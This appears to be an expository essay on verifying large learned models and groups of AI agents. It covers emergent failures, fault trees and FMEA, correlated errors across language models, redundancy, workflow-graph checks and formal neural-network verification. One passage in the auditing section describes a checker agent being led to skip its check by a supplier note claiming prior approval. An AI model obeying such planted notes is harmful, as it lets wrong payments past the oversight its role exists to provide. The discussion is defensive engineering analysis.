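# Verifying the safety of large learned models and groups of interacting AI agents

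## Systems, parts and what verification can show

Verification means showing that a system meets a specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do. When engineers verify brakes, bridges or payroll programs, they usually rely on how the system was designed. Its designer split it into components, gave each one a fixed role (a function that stays the same whatever the other components do) and wrote down what passes between them. Engineers can therefore test a brake cylinder by itself on a bench, and the result is still informative once the cylinder is in a car.

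Large learned models and agent ensembles fit this picture badly. A large learned model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from instructions that a designer wrote. An agent ensemble is two or more AI agents whose outputs affect one another. Here, an AI agent is a program in which a model chooses actions, such as sending a message or placing an order.

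For example, a firm might have three purchasing agents that may each spend up to 400 a day, while the firm's own limit is 1,000 a day. If all three spend their full 400, each agent complies with its limit, but the firm spends 1,200. An auditor who examined the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong. Here the problem is easy to find by adding up the agents' limits, but a system whose parts each comply can also fail when nobody can calculate their combined effect in advance.

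### Three kinds of result

People use the word "verified" for results of very different strength. The strongest is a proof over all permitted inputs. Suppose that every order from one purchasing agent goes through a short program, which keeps a running total for the day and releases an order only if the total plus the new price is at most 400. The total starts at zero and no release can raise it above 400, so it never exceeds 400, whatever the agent orders and in any sequence. The proof covers an unlimited number of cases without testing any of them. It assumes that the agent has no other way to pay and that the firm is charged the price on the order. It also establishes only what the specification states. Three such proofs, one per agent, prove that the firm spends at most 1,200 a day, but not that it stays within a limit of 1,000.

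A result of this kind is seldom possible for the whole behaviour of a learned system. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat a specification as a yes-or-no test that a system passes only if all of its behaviours conform, but they concede that a trained agent commonly meets its specification only "most of the time" or under certain conditions. For such a system, the natural result is a statistical bound from samples. Suppose a tester simulates n days of purchasing, each drawn independently, and sees no breach of the firm's limit. If the true chance of a breach on any day is p, the chance of n clean days is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A thousand clean days therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that breaches happen on fewer than about 0.3% of days. A firm whose agents were at that bound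 would still see about one breach a year. The bound applies only to days like the simulated ones, and making it ten times tighter takes ten times as many days.

The third kind of result is a judgement from inspection. A reviewer reads the agents' instructions, the spending program, the logs or perhaps the internal activity of the model, and decides whether the system is adequate. This judgement comes with no guarantee over all inputs and no error rate, and two reviewers may disagree. Still, inspection would expose the purchasing fault soonest, because a reviewer only has to compare the three small limits with the large one. The other two kinds of result also depend on human judgement, because only a person can judge whether the specification is the right one or whether the simulated days resemble real ones.

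### When parts can be studied separately

Checking a system part by part is attractive mainly because it takes less work. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this kind of saving with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who searches blindly must try fifty billion billion combinations on average. If the safe is defective, so that each dial clicks at its correct setting, about five hundred trials are enough. Verifying components separately could save work in the same way, but only if whether one component is correct does not depend on the others, just as the correct setting of one dial does not depend on the positions of the rest.

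Few real systems satisfy that condition exactly. Simon called those that come close "nearly decomposable". His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Walls that insulate well but not perfectly divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide the rooms into cubicles. The cubicles start at very different temperatures. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

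A table of coefficients r_ij describes the heat flow, with each coefficient giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The coefficient is zero where two cubicles share no wall, large where they share a partition inside a room, and small where a room wall separates them. If the table lists the cubicles room by room, all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every coefficient outside the blocks is below some small number ε. In a system with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature.

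A tester who studies one room alone will get nearly the right answer over an hour, but not over a week, because by then the weak links have had time to act. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were very rare among all conceivable systems but common in nature and in organisations, where departments work much as the rooms do. He allowed exceptions, such as household consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of an economy and so breaks the block pattern. A record that every agent in a group reads and writes could do the same. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that the 1962 paper left out a further difficulty, non-linear causes. Heat flow is proportional to the difference in temperature, so a weak link has a weak effect. But in a system with thresholds, a faint signal at the wrong moment can set off a large response.

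Weak links are not enough to protect the firm in any case. Put the three purchasing agents in separate buildings with no contact at all, and they are as decomposable as anything can be, yet together they can still spend 1,200. Near-decomposability describes how strongly the parts influence one another. It leaves open how the property named in the specification depends on the parts, and for that the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt has supplied a test. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, lists four conditions under which a property of the whole is a mere aggregate of properties of the parts:

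- Intersubstitution: the property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
- Size scaling: adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property, and leaves its character alone.
- Decomposition and reaggregation: the property survives taking the system apart and grouping the parts differently.
- Linearity: the parts neither reinforce nor inhibit one another in producing the property.

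Mass meets all four conditions, and it is the only true aggregate among the physical and biological cases in Wimsatt's table. Critical mass, the amount of fissile material that sustains a chain reaction, fails the conditions on size and linearity. Two lumps that are harmless apart can be lethal when placed side by side.

The firm's total spending behaves like mass: it remains a plain sum if the agents are swapped, regrouped or joined by a fourth. Compliance with the firm's spending limit depends on the number of agents. Two agents with caps of 400 cannot exceed a limit of 1,000, but three identical agents could spend 1,200. Compliance therefore fails the size condition, much as critical mass does, although no purchasing agent needs to cause another to spend more. A quantity can be the sum of its parts even when a requirement on that quantity does not add up in the same way.

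Wimsatt also warns that properties look more aggregative than they are, because people forget what they held constant. He gives the example of idealised amplifiers, which multiply a signal by the same total factor in any order when connected in series. If some are connected in parallel, the position of each matters. Real amplifiers are linear only within a certain range, so their order matters even in series. Likewise, a finding that components combine harmlessly covers only one way of connecting them.

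### Harm without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow approached the same subject by studying accidents. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, published after much of the core of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant melted in 1979, sorts hazardous systems along two dimensions. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unplanned and unexpected ways that the people in charge cannot see or cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly changes others, with little slack in between.

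Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. Perrow's encyclopaedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a dam as tightly coupled but simple, because a failure in one part is easy to understand but still brings down other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can step in for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Three Mile Island was both complex and tightly coupled. Four failures combined there, though the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

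Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, though rare, and that society should abandon or drastically redesign the most dangerous ones. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept his two dimensions, complexity and coupling, but reject his pessimism. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also simplify and decouple systems. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers divided the sky into sectors with strictly limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. This seems the better reading of Perrow's own evidence, since designers choose,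 at least in part, how complex and tightly coupled a system is.

Dulac and colleagues' second point matters more for AI agents. The accidents Perrow describes begin with failures, but some accidents happen when components that all work as intended interact unsafely, as in the purchasing example.

Altmann and colleagues formally define this situation as emergence. In philosophy, Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, applies the word to things that depend materially on their small-scale parts but have some autonomy from them, both in what they are and in what they cause. Scientists usually mean something more modest. According to Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, most of them call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, which leaves room for a full explanation in terms of the parts. Altmann and colleagues adopt a definition based on specifications.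 The designer wants the whole system to satisfy a specification F*. Because no one can usually derive each agent's behaviour directly from F*, the designer writes a local specification for each agent (F̂₁, F̂₂ and so on) and hopes that together they amount to F*. Emergence occurs when the agents satisfy every local specification but the whole system violates F*.

In the purchasing example, each F̂ requires an agent to spend at most 400, and F* requires the firm to spend at most 1,000. Any day on which each agent keeps to its cap but the total is between 1,001 and 1,200 is a case of emergence. A development team normally approximates twice, first when it splits the global specification into local ones and again when training produces an agent that meets its local specification imperfectly. The overspending in this example comes only from the first approximation, so perfect training would not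 prevent it.

To see the effect in running systems, Altmann and colleagues built small grid worlds. In one, two agents start at equal distances from the only doorway between two rooms, and each has a target on the far side. The researchers derived each agent's behaviour without the other present, some by planning and some by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and then ran the two together. Each agent takes the shortest route, which works when it is alone, but together they reach the doorway at the same moment and block each other until the run ends at thirty steps. Adding a waypoint that sends one of the learning agents on a detour lets both reach their targets, in thirteen steps on average. Changing the weights of certain squares does the same for the planning agents, in 16.8 steps on average.

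These are toy worlds, as the researchers say themselves, and only six of the ten training runs for the doorway task converged. The definition also makes emergence relative to a stated requirement, so if the firm raised its limit to 1,200, the emergent failure would vanish although no agent had changed its behaviour. Applying the definition also requires knowing F*. A firm knows its budget, but for a general-purpose assistant there may be no complete statement of what the whole system should do. Altmann and colleagues attribute emergence to interaction, but the purchasing agents can overspend without ever being in contact. Their failure comes from a mismatch between specifications, while the doorway failure involves both a mismatch and the agents' effects on one another. These two faults may call for different remedies.

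### Where fixed roles are missing

The biologist Richard Levins classified systems by how far one can study their parts separately, and Wimsatt builds on his scheme. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, an engineer can fully specify each part in isolation, and the wiring determines what the whole does. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what the relevant parts are. Most methods of checking parts assume a composed system.

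A trained network is closer to the evolved kind. Its layers and the numerical weights that connect them are easy to identify, but training adjusted those weights jointly to improve the output of the whole, and no designer assigned a function to any single unit. One unit may take part in several functions, and other units may compensate when a researcher disables it, so dividing the network into layers or units may not separate its functions.

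Agents in a group can also lack assigned roles. A firm could arrange its purchasing as a pipeline, in which the first agent drafts an order, the second checks the price and the third approves or refuses, and each passes its output only to the next. The designer has assigned the roles, so an auditor can check whether each agent performs its own. The firm could instead use an open group, in which every agent can message every other, choose what to share and hand over work. An agent that has spent its 400 may then pass the rest of its order to a colleague with money left. Both stay within their caps, but the firm's spending climbs towards 1,200 on days when it would otherwise have stopped lower. Each agent's behaviour in the open group depends on messages from the others, and a test of one agent alone doesn't include those messages.

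The two levels are independent. A pipeline of language models has fixed roles between its agents but none inside them, whereas a group of simple trading programs may have fixed roles inside each program but none between them. A diagram of a pipeline does not prove that the agents keep to it. Simon remarked that the formal hierarchy of a human organisation exists only on paper, because the real one has many other connections. Agents that share a file or a budget have such connections too. Engineers can write a "contract" stating what each part guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings, but someone must still check whether those assumptions hold.

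Researchers and engineers use six broad approaches to verify that large learned models and groups of interacting AI agents are safe. They audit parts that have fixed roles, prove properties of a learned model, inspect its internal workings, test the assembled system, analyse hazards across the whole system including the people in it, or check agents' actions against formal rules. The approaches differ on four questions: when guarantees about the parts hold for the whole, whether interaction between agents causes the failures people attribute to it, whether test results hold in deployment, and how far different kinds of partial evidence can combine to support an argument that a system is safe enough to use.

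## Auditing parts that have fixed roles

Component-wise auditing applies ordinary engineering practice to AI systems. An auditor lists the components, writes a specification for each, checks whether each meets its specification, and then works out how their failures could combine. The approach requires components with fixed roles, so designers who want to use it usually have to plan for the audit when they build the system.

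### Why engineers audit parts

Suppose a firm buys supplies through a pipeline. An agent drafts each order, two checkers separately compare the order's price with the supplier's catalogue, and a payment program pays only if both approve. If the firm pays a wrong price, the records of what passed between the parts show where the mistake arose and which parts should have caught it. The firm can reuse a checker in another pipeline without repeating all its tests. When a vendor replaces the model inside one checker, the firm only has to retest that checker.

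Fixed roles also let a designer choose which part the most important guarantee depends on. Nobody can prove much about what a language model will do, but a small program that controls all payments, like the one that enforces each purchasing agent's cap, works even when the agent misbehaves. The guarantee then doesn't depend on any learned component, which is probably the best argument for fixed roles.

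Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, noted that even aviation regulators certified each aircraft as a whole and had no established basis for certifying a piece of software separately. He argued that this held back modular components, which makers could otherwise have certified mostly in advance and used in several aircraft. A certifier also has to consider how a module behaves when the components around it fail, which testing it in normal conditions does not show.

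### Listing failures and combining them

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each part, the analyst asks how it could fail, what the failure would do to the system and what would stop the harm. For the purchasing pipeline, with a wrong payment as the harm, the main entries are these:

| Part | How it can fail | Effect | What would stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
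| Drafting agent | Writes a wrong price | The firm overpays if nobody notices | Either checker |
| Checker A | Approves a wrong price | None if checker B objects | Checker B |
| Checker B | Approves a wrong price | None if checker A objects | Checker A |
| Payment program | Pays despite an objection | The firm overpays | Nothing |

Only the payment program has nothing behind it, so the firm should keep that part simple and verify it most thoroughly.

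The second column is hard to fill in for AI agents, because a language model can fail in ways that its assigned role does not suggest. Records of past failures help with this. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who annotated more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. An analyst could check each part of a new system for all 14. However, some of them, such as conflicting objectives between agents, belong to no single part, so a table with one row per part has no obvious place for them.

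FMEA also takes failures one at a time, so no row covers the case in which both checkers approve the same wrong price. Fault trees cover such combinations. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged further numerical work at the agency. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident of 1986, after which it began to use fault trees more.

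The analyst starts a fault tree with the harm and works backwards. The firm pays a wrong price if the drafting agent writes one and it gets past the checks. It gets past the checks if both checkers approve it or if the payment program ignores an objection. The analyst then lists the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. Here there are two:

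- The agent writes a wrong price, checker A approves it and checker B approves it.
- The agent writes a wrong price and the payment program ignores an objection.

If a proof has ruled out the fault in the payment program, the only remaining combination of failures is the one involving the two checkers, and its probability depends on how often both miss the same error.

### Failures with a common cause

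Suppose each checker misses 1 wrong price in 100. If the misses are independent, both checkers miss 1 wrong price in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If the drafting agent gets 1 price in 50 wrong, the firm pays a wrong price on 1 order in 500,000.

The checkers may well not be independent. They may run on the same model or trip over the same ambiguous product description. Engineers usually allow for this with the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the idea to Fleming and describes it as still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. If each checker misses an error with probability p, then approximately:

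P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared miss, and the second is the chance that two separate misses coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. A common cause behind a tenth of the misses therefore makes joint misses almost eleven times as frequent as they would be if all misses were independent. The firm would then pay a wrong price on about one order in 46,000.

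A third checker would barely help. Three independent checkers would all miss the same error once in a million, but with the shared cause the rate is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 1 in 999. Under this model, no number of extra checkers can bring the rate below 1 in 1,000. Improving the original two would help much more. If each missed only 1 error in 1,000 and β stayed the same, both would miss about 1 error in 9,900.

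### How often language models fail together

For language models, β has to be measured. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. When both models were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

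These results are good evidence that models share misconceptions, but neither percentage can serve as β. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so their percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong. That frequency is all that matters for checkers that can only approve or object, because two checkers that miss the same error have necessarily given the same answer.

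Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured something closer, which is how often every model in a pool is wrong on the same question. The best of fifteen models was wrong on 7.7% of questions from a mix of four standard tests, and all fifteen were wrong on 3.3%, so about 43% of the best model's errors were on questions that every other model also got wrong. On a harder test the figures were 15% and 3%, a share of 20%. With those shares in place of β = 0.1, the two checkers would miss the same error about once in 230 or once in 480. These estimates are rough, because the whole pool was wrong on only 16 questions in the mix and 6 on the harder test, and answering exam questions is different from checking prices. Still, they suggest that 10% is an optimistic assumption.

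Chen also showed that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose that checkers A and B each miss half of all errors, independently, and that checker C misses an error exactly when A and B both miss it or both catch it. Any two of the checkers are independent, but a quarter of the errors get past all three, compared with an eighth under full independence. Something similar may happen with real models. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. A faulty answer key could also make every model appear wrong at once, and with only 17 such problems, a few bad answers would matter.

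Correlated errors also limit how much a group of models can improve a numerical estimate. If the errors of n estimates have the same correlation ρ between each pair, the estimates are together only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty models are as informative as about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise this above 1/0.59, or about 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for models that judge other models' answers.

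Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found more agreement in errors within a company than between companies, but the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers the likely explanation that companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes that shared search indexes and tools can also mislead even quite different models in the same way. In the purchasing pipeline, both checkers would approve a wrong price if it appeared in the catalogue they both consult.

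### What redundancy still achieves

Redundancy can still be useful when errors are correlated. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program without contact with each other, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake. They computed the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them, which is smaller when the points form an obtuse triangle.

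Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst trio failed on 419. Protection against a bad program is valuable because a buyer often can't identify one in advance. For example, a program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a one in eight chance of passing 200 random tests.

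Voting helps a buyer much less if they already know which component is best. More than half of the programs in that experiment never failed, so voting could not improve on them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of fifteen models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the most reliable pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the better model alone.

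The part that combines the answers can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and the components outvote the right answer with probability q, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)q, which is never less than v, however many components the designer adds. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, used this formula to audit three models that read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals and voted on the result. They calculated that a 5% failure rate in the voting program would largely eliminate the system's advantage over the middle model.

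In the runs, voting corrected 36 of 37 individual errors. The remaining one got through after a server error removed one model and the voting program fell back on the other two. The fallback rule required both to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. The researchers' failure model did not include this fallback. Nine chemicals are too few for firm conclusions about the models, but the case shows that an analyst can easily check every component and still overlook the rule that combines their outputs.

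### Building AI systems out of roles

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has proposed ways of organising advanced AI that would suit this kind of audit. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could consist of many services instead of one agent with broad goals. Each service would perform a bounded task, and some of these tasks would be steps in developing new services. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. His later open agency model extends this idea to large decisions. Some systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose between them, and further systems carry out the chosen plan and monitor the results.

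An auditor could examine each role separately, for instance by planting faults in plans and counting how many the critics find. But a general-purpose model assigned a narrow role may not keep to it. And if the proposer and the critic run on similar models, the critic may miss the faults that the proposer is likely to introduce.

Developers already build simpler systems out of roles. Toolkits such as LangGraph and CrewAI let them lay out a workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool or a human approval, and each arrow is a permitted transition. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts the graph from four such toolkits and checks it before anyone runs the system. To test whether a person must approve every payment, the program deletes all the human-approval nodes and searches the graph from its starting point. If the search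 still reaches a payment, that route bypasses approval, and the program prints it. The program also checks for dead ends and unreachable exits. To check a rule about order, such as that a person must review each email before the agent drafts another, it searches every reachable combination of the current step and the state of the rule.

Xavier and colleagues tried this on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural faults and ten had no human approval. In one workflow, the search found a missing review that ten random runs had not revealed. On artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about a tenth of a second. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects, so the results are weak evidence of how common such faults are in practice.

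The method requires a finite graph that is fixed in advance. If agents can recruit new agents or change the routes while running, someone must check the graph again after each change. The program also has to read the graph correctly. In LangGraph, it identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in the step's name, so it would presumably count a model call with that word in its name as a human approval. The program checks only the route, so it cannot detect when an approver at a correctly placed step lets a bad order through.

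### What the audit needs

Auditing each component separately is enough only if each one keeps its role whatever the others do. Designers can partly ensure this with ordinary software that controls which tools an agent has, which agents it can message and the order in which steps run. They have much less control over how a model responds to the text it receives. For example, a checker may stop checking after reading a note in which a supplier claims that the price is already approved. Instructing the checker to ignore such notes makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

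The auditor must also know every way the components can affect one another. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby warns that designers can overlook some interfaces, such as the equipment that several components control, and create others unintentionally, such as shared resources. Aircraft designers limit unintended interactions by giving each program its own share of processor time and memory, so that even a faulty or malicious program cannot disturb the rest. Designers of AI agents can do much the same by using separate accounts, separate storage and logged messages, although they give up some of the flexibility of an open group. Effects through the outside world are harder to remove. For example, two purchasing agents that never exchange messages still affect each other if one buys the last of the stock the other needs.

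Finally, shared causes of failure must be rare enough for the purpose. Design alone cannot ensure this, because the errors of different models are strongly correlated. A designer can make one of the two checkers an ordinary program, which would not share a language model's misreadings, but an error in the catalogue would mislead both. The firm has to measure how often its components still fail together on its own tasks, and repeat the measurement whenever a model changes.

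Many agent systems will not meet these conditions. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, argues that failures often arise from how planning, memory, tools, users and other agents interact. It concludes that evidence about components must come with evidence about complete runs.

Even when the conditions are met, the three purchasing agents can together exceed the firm's limit, because their separate caps add up to more than that limit. An FMEA lists spending above the cap as a failure of each agent and finds that the spending program prevents it. A check of the workflow graph confirms that every order goes through such a program. Neither check detects that the firm can overspend. A fault tree is more likely to reveal this because it starts from the firm's overspending, but the auditor would have to include an event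 in which nothing fails and the three agents spend what they are allowed to spend. Someone must therefore also show that the specifications of the parts together imply the specification of the whole, which is the purpose of assume-guarantee reasoning.

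## Proving properties of a learned model

In the purchasing pipeline, the firm can prove that its payment program works, but it can only estimate how often a checker approves a wrong price. That estimate comes from tests, which are informative only about inputs like those tested. But a trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so researchers can try to prove what it does on every input in a given region, including inputs that nobody will ever test.

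Proof is most useful when failures are rare or when someone is searching for them. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who adjusts an input step by step may still find it quickly. A proof that covers a region of inputs rules out such faults anywhere in that region.

### What a verifier has to show

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the problem for a network f, a set X of permitted inputs and a property ψ of the output. The verifier must decide whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. In practice, verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. Showing that none exists proves the property.

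Researchers most often study a property called local robustness. Here X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and the network must give all of them the correct label.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as true when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they either prove the property or return "unknown".

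Proving a property also requires stating it precisely. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) remarks that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. Proofs therefore concern narrower properties, such as robustness and fairness. A fairness property might be that a network assessing loan applications ignores sensitive attributes.

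### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks that researchers verify use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and this output:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 1.5. The true maximum is 1, because y is the distance between the two inputs, but a verifier has to derive this from the formula.

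The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −1 and 1, so the ReLU of each lies between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5, because the method doesn't account for the two terms depending on the same inputs, which prevents them from both being 1.

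Branch and bound recovers the missing information by splitting the problem into cases. If x1 is at least x2, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If x1 is smaller than x2, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property for all inputs.

CROWN, an algorithm used in several leading verifiers, makes the split unnecessary here by bounding each ReLU with a straight line instead of a constant. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two terms gives (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1.

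Bounding a ReLU with a straight line is not always enough to prove a property. One of Bollig's examples is a small network that computes the larger of two numbers. For inputs between 0 and 1, it reduces to ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. Bounding the ReLU with the same line gives an upper bound on the output of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. To prove that the output never exceeds 1.2, a verifier using this line has to split the problem into two cases. The output equals x1 when x1 is at least x2 and equals x2 otherwise, and neither input can exceed 1.

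### The cost of splitting

Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. A network with 300 such ReLUs has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. A good verifier examines far fewer because the bounds often settle many cases at once, but this isn't guaranteed.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every such network would also be fast on a large family of famously hard problems. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks, and VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses a similar translation as a test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe the test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Each true-or-false variable of a puzzle becomes an input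 between 0 and 1. Half of the network evaluates the puzzle, and the other half checks that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that determines whether a counterexample exists also determines whether the puzzle can be solved.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks can be much easier to verify. Some researchers try to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. Questions about several agents acting over time can be even harder than questions about a single network.

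### Which networks and properties verifiers handle

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, gives the best picture of current practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks in 2025. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 separate questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and processes many cases in parallel on a GPU.

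Many of the questions concern the robustness of image classifiers, but others come from engineering. One benchmark tests ten properties of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Another checks whether the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part moves in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. Others check whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, or whether predicted power flows stay close to the limits of an electricity grid. The inputs in these cases are physical quantities such as speeds or loads, so an engineer can describe a meaningful region of them.

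The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It entered the competition in 2022, so the maximum size hasn't grown for four years. The 18 questions about it cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A tool that runs out of time on a question scores zero, so the competition may include questions that no tool has answered.

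Ladner and colleagues report results for smaller classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. The verifier could prove that the network was right on 66.0% of the images for any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, was right on 57.2% of images and provably robust on 35.5%. Across six networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of 60,000 questions, and on 14% for one wide network.

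The regions can also be very small. In one benchmark, the task is to verify whether an indoor robot's classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of this is a real guarantee, but an engineer can learn little from it about how the robot would cope with a knocked camera.

More hardware helps with only some of these limits, because extra memory doesn't reduce the number of cases a verifier must check. A verifier needs more memory than the network itself because it also stores the coefficients of the bounding lines. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two GPUs. When they divided only the stored weights and reassembled each layer as needed, the bounds were identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. When they also divided the calculation, memory use halved, but the bounds on a six-layer network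 moved by more than 700, far too much to be useful. Dividing the weights helped less once the verifier started splitting cases, because most of the memory then went to settings it stores for each neuron.

### Faulty verifiers and rounding errors

A program can contain mistakes even when the method it implements is sound. The competition therefore awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One benchmark consists of networks with hidden counterexamples, to catch verifiers that claim to have proved a false property. One entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as true when a thorough search fails to find a violation, and its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound. Another, vibecheck, came second although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Independent checks are especially important for such a tool because nobody may have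 examined its code closely.

A subtler problem is that verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, while computers round after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the order in which they add. Near a decision boundary, the real program may therefore behave differently from the network in the proof. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 competition required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools that claimed a proof.

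*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a condition under which rounding makes no difference. If all inputs, weights and intermediate results are whole multiples of suitable binary fractions, and the absolute values added at each neuron never total more than 2^24 of the relevant units, standard 32-bit arithmetic computes every sum exactly, in any order. Running the network on every permitted input then amounts to a proof.

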